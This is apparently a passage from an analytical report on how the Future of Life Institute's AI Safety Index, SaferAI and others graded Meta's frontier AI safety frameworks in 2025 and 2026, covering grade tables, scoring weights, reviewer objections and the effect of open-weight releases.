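| July 2025 | 2025 | D (1.06) | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D+ | F |
| December 2025 | 2025 | D (1.10) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D+ | F |
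| July 2026 | 2026 | D+ (1.32) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | C- | F |

For the 2026 edition, the Institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey. Seven experts on AI and its governance then graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. The domains contain 37 indicators with no fixed weights, so each expert decided what mattered most. The Institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, so safety frameworks make up a sixth of the overall score.

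Meta's rise from F to D in July 2025 is weak evidence that its first framework was good. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all gained more in the same edition, so the whole industry may have improved or the panel may have graded more generously.

The rise in July 2026 is more informative, because the three leaders' scores hardly moved while Meta's went up by 0.22. The new framework can account for only about half of that increase. A D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7, and a C- covers scores from 1.7 to just under 2.0, so Meta's move from D+ to C- raised its framework score by less than 0.7 and its overall score by less than 0.12.

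The rest came from other domains. Meta's grades for risk assessment, governance and information sharing all rose. The Muse Spark preparedness report, which Meta published five weeks before the evidence cutoff, may have contributed to the higher risk assessment grade. Meta's grade for current harms fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited its record on children's safety, which is unrelated to the framework and includes a $375 million jury finding.

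Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth. Meta would have reached fourth even with an unchanged score, because xAI and the Chinese company Z.ai both fell below Meta's old score.

### What the reviewers thought of each version

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (full report, December 2025) praises Meta's outcome-based thresholds but criticises Meta for setting the trigger for safeguards too high and leaving it unclear who had authority. The 2026 framework partly addressed both criticisms by lowering the standard to "substantially contribute" and naming decision-makers.

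In 2026 reviewers credited Meta with "strong threat modeling" and welcomed its new willingness to engage with frontier AI risks. They objected that the framework narrows which risks count, leaves thresholds undisclosed and gives the board no power over deployment. The objection about thresholds fits chemical and biological weapons best, because the Institute's own evidence sheet records some numerical thresholds for cyberattacks and loss of control but none for those weapons. Reviewers raised the objection about the board before Zuckerberg promised in August to let directors approve the criteria for releases.

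The Institute also listed Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause. For Meta, this presumably refers to the change from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations".

Meta's AI research test received little attention. The evidence sheet on safety frameworks mentions automated research among the thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. For Meta, it describes the two stages of loss-of-control testing but omits that one of the scenarios concerns AI research, a subject it mentions only in a list of Meta's planned mitigations. A reviewer who relied on the sheet might not have realised Meta had added the test.

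Reviewers considered the ability to automate AI research when assessing other companies. One praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research, and another criticised xAI for having no data on AI research. The Institute's main recommendations to Meta, however, concerned whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits.

Meta got another F in the existential safety domain, where the loss-of-control rules seemed most likely to help. That domain covers a company's overall strategy, internal monitoring and safety research, so a new threshold is only a small part of it. Because any score below 0.7 is an F, Meta could have improved without its grade changing.

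The Institute's summary lists Meta's loss-of-control rules among several efforts that panelists judged "entirely inadequate". But in the detailed findings, those words come from a single reviewer describing Anthropic's plan, so they are poor evidence of what the panel thought of Meta's rules.

### How SaferAI's criteria treat a missing risk

SaferAI rated Meta's risk management "very weak" in October 2024 (Chow, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, 2024). By July 2025 Meta had a framework, and its score had risen from 14% to 22% (MLex, *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find*, 2025). Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI used 65 criteria (Semafor, *AI risk management practices are severely lacking*, 2025). A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject and 100% if its treatment is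 exemplary.

SaferAI gives risk identification a quarter of the total weight, according to a scoring sheet from the Future of Life Institute (2025). This category covers known risks, which research has already described, and unknown risks, which a company would have to discover for itself.

| | Weight | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying known risks | 40% | 30% | 30% | 18% | 13% | 13% |
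| Finding unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk identification as a whole | | 28% | 27% | 17% | 33% | 5% |

The mark for known risks is the average of two others. Meta got 25% for covering the risks in the literature and 0% for justifying what it left out. The zero is hard to dispute, since Meta gave no specific reason for leaving AI research off its list. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did little better on justification, with 10% each.

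The marks for coverage and justification each count for 5% of a company's total score. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 50% for coverage. Matching them would have raised Meta's total by little more than one percentage point. Full marks for both criteria would have raised it by almost nine points, from 22% to about 31%.

Adding AI research alone might have raised Meta's score very little, since Google DeepMind already had thresholds for AI research and got the same 25% for coverage. A company that adds a risk can also earn marks for the thresholds and safeguards that go with it, so the full effect could be somewhat larger.

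Meta still had the highest mark of the five for identifying risks. This must be because of risk modelling, which makes up the remaining 40% of that mark. The weights imply that Meta scored about 70% on it. Risk modelling means working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm, as Meta did in its threat scenarios. The method that earned Meta its best marks probably also kept AI research out of the framework, because it required a scenario that testers could simulate.

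An assessor who gave more weight to coverage could reasonably have ranked Meta lower. If known risks counted for 70% of this part, unknown risks for 10% and modelling for 20%, Meta would fall from first to third with about 23%, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, which would both have just under 30%.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in full and applies it to twelve companies. Scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best commitment on every criterion from its competitors would score 51%. Low scores are to be expected, because the method compares the frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop it.

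They also found that safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped across the industry, which makes Meta's 2025 omission less exceptional. Companies typically described research they still had to do, as Meta's 2026 plans for loss of control mostly do. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, so the 22% is not its latest rating of Meta.

### How open release affects the marks

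The clearest example of open release lowering a score predates both frameworks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, at the University of Cambridge, scored several companies' safety policies and gave Meta 48%. Meta did well on research into AI risks but lost marks mainly for security (including protecting model weights) and for preventing and monitoring misuse. The Centre acknowledged that this touched on an "emotive debate" about open source.

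A company that publishes its weights will lose marks on such criteria however carefully it tests its models. That is fair if the score is meant to count the controls a company keeps, but less fair if it is meant to measure danger, because a weak model that anyone can download may be safer than a powerful one behind filters. The company also gets no credit for faults that outsiders find by studying the weights.

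SaferAI's method has a similar tendency, because Stelling and colleagues expect companies to prevent theft of their models and to use safeguards such as filters and monitoring.

Open release probably matters less in the Future of Life Institute's index. One of nine indicators under current harms measures whether a company stops people from training away a model's safeguards, which is very hard to prevent when the weights are open. If reviewers weighted every indicator equally, that indicator would account for about 2% of the overall score. Another indicator, under existential safety, covers support for outside researchers, including access to models. That could favour an open developer, but Meta got an F for existential safety even when Llama was its main line of models.

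None of the Institute's 37 indicators covers whether a company would publish a model that can do AI research. A framework could have a well-written research threshold and still allow such a release, as Meta's does on the narrower reading of who might lose control. The Institute stopped collecting evidence before Meta released Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open, so its 2026 grades do not reflect Meta's return to open weights.

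### Grading documents and conduct

Assessors can read a framework much more easily than they can find out whether a company follows it. Stelling and colleagues warn that written commitments may not match practice, and that their scores mostly reflect whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. METR's comparison, which gives no scores, has the same limitation.

The Institute also tries to judge conduct, which can produce quite different results. Meta's whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks in 2026, but the company's record lowered its governance grade. Reviewers objected that Meta had actively enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company. They also found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in the index. Meta's frameworks provide for such trials, so reading them alone would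 give too favourable an impression.

The Institute says it must assume that companies' official reports are truthful, and it cannot assess how well companies protect model weights because they rarely disclose this. For a company with an unreleased model that can do AI research, protection against theft may matter more than anything in its published framework. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

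Assessors can disagree even when they use the same headings to judge similar documents. In July 2025, SaferAI scored Meta's framework slightly higher than Google DeepMind's. Five months later, the Institute's reviewers used SaferAI's four main headings and gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. Google DeepMind had published a new version by then, which may explain part of the gap, but the reviewers could also choose their own weights.

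With so few reviewers, one person can also noticeably change the average. If four people graded a domain and one of them changed a D to a C, the average would rise by 0.25. The panel gained a member in 2026, and the Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of Meta's improvement came from reviewers changing their minds and how much from the change in panel.

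The Institute also has a position of its own, as its leader's call for a pause showed. Outside experts set the grades, but the Institute chooses the experts and the indicators. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Zuckerberg could hardly endorse that, because he wants to give superintelligence to everyone. But the indicator is one of ten in a single domain, so it cannot have lowered Meta's score by much.

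Assessors generally reward specific promises, but California's SB 53 may encourage companies to make vague ones. Stelling and colleagues point out that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. A company that says exactly what test result would stop a release will score better but also be easier to fine.

Meta is not known to have replied publicly to any of these grades. It did answer the Institute's 2026 survey, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Z.ai.

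Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that could produce better evidence than either kind of grade. According to the Institute, it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law's rules on safety frameworks. Meta's 2026 framework describes no internal or external audit. An auditor with access to Meta's records could check whether the company had run its AI research test on each new model and acted on the results.
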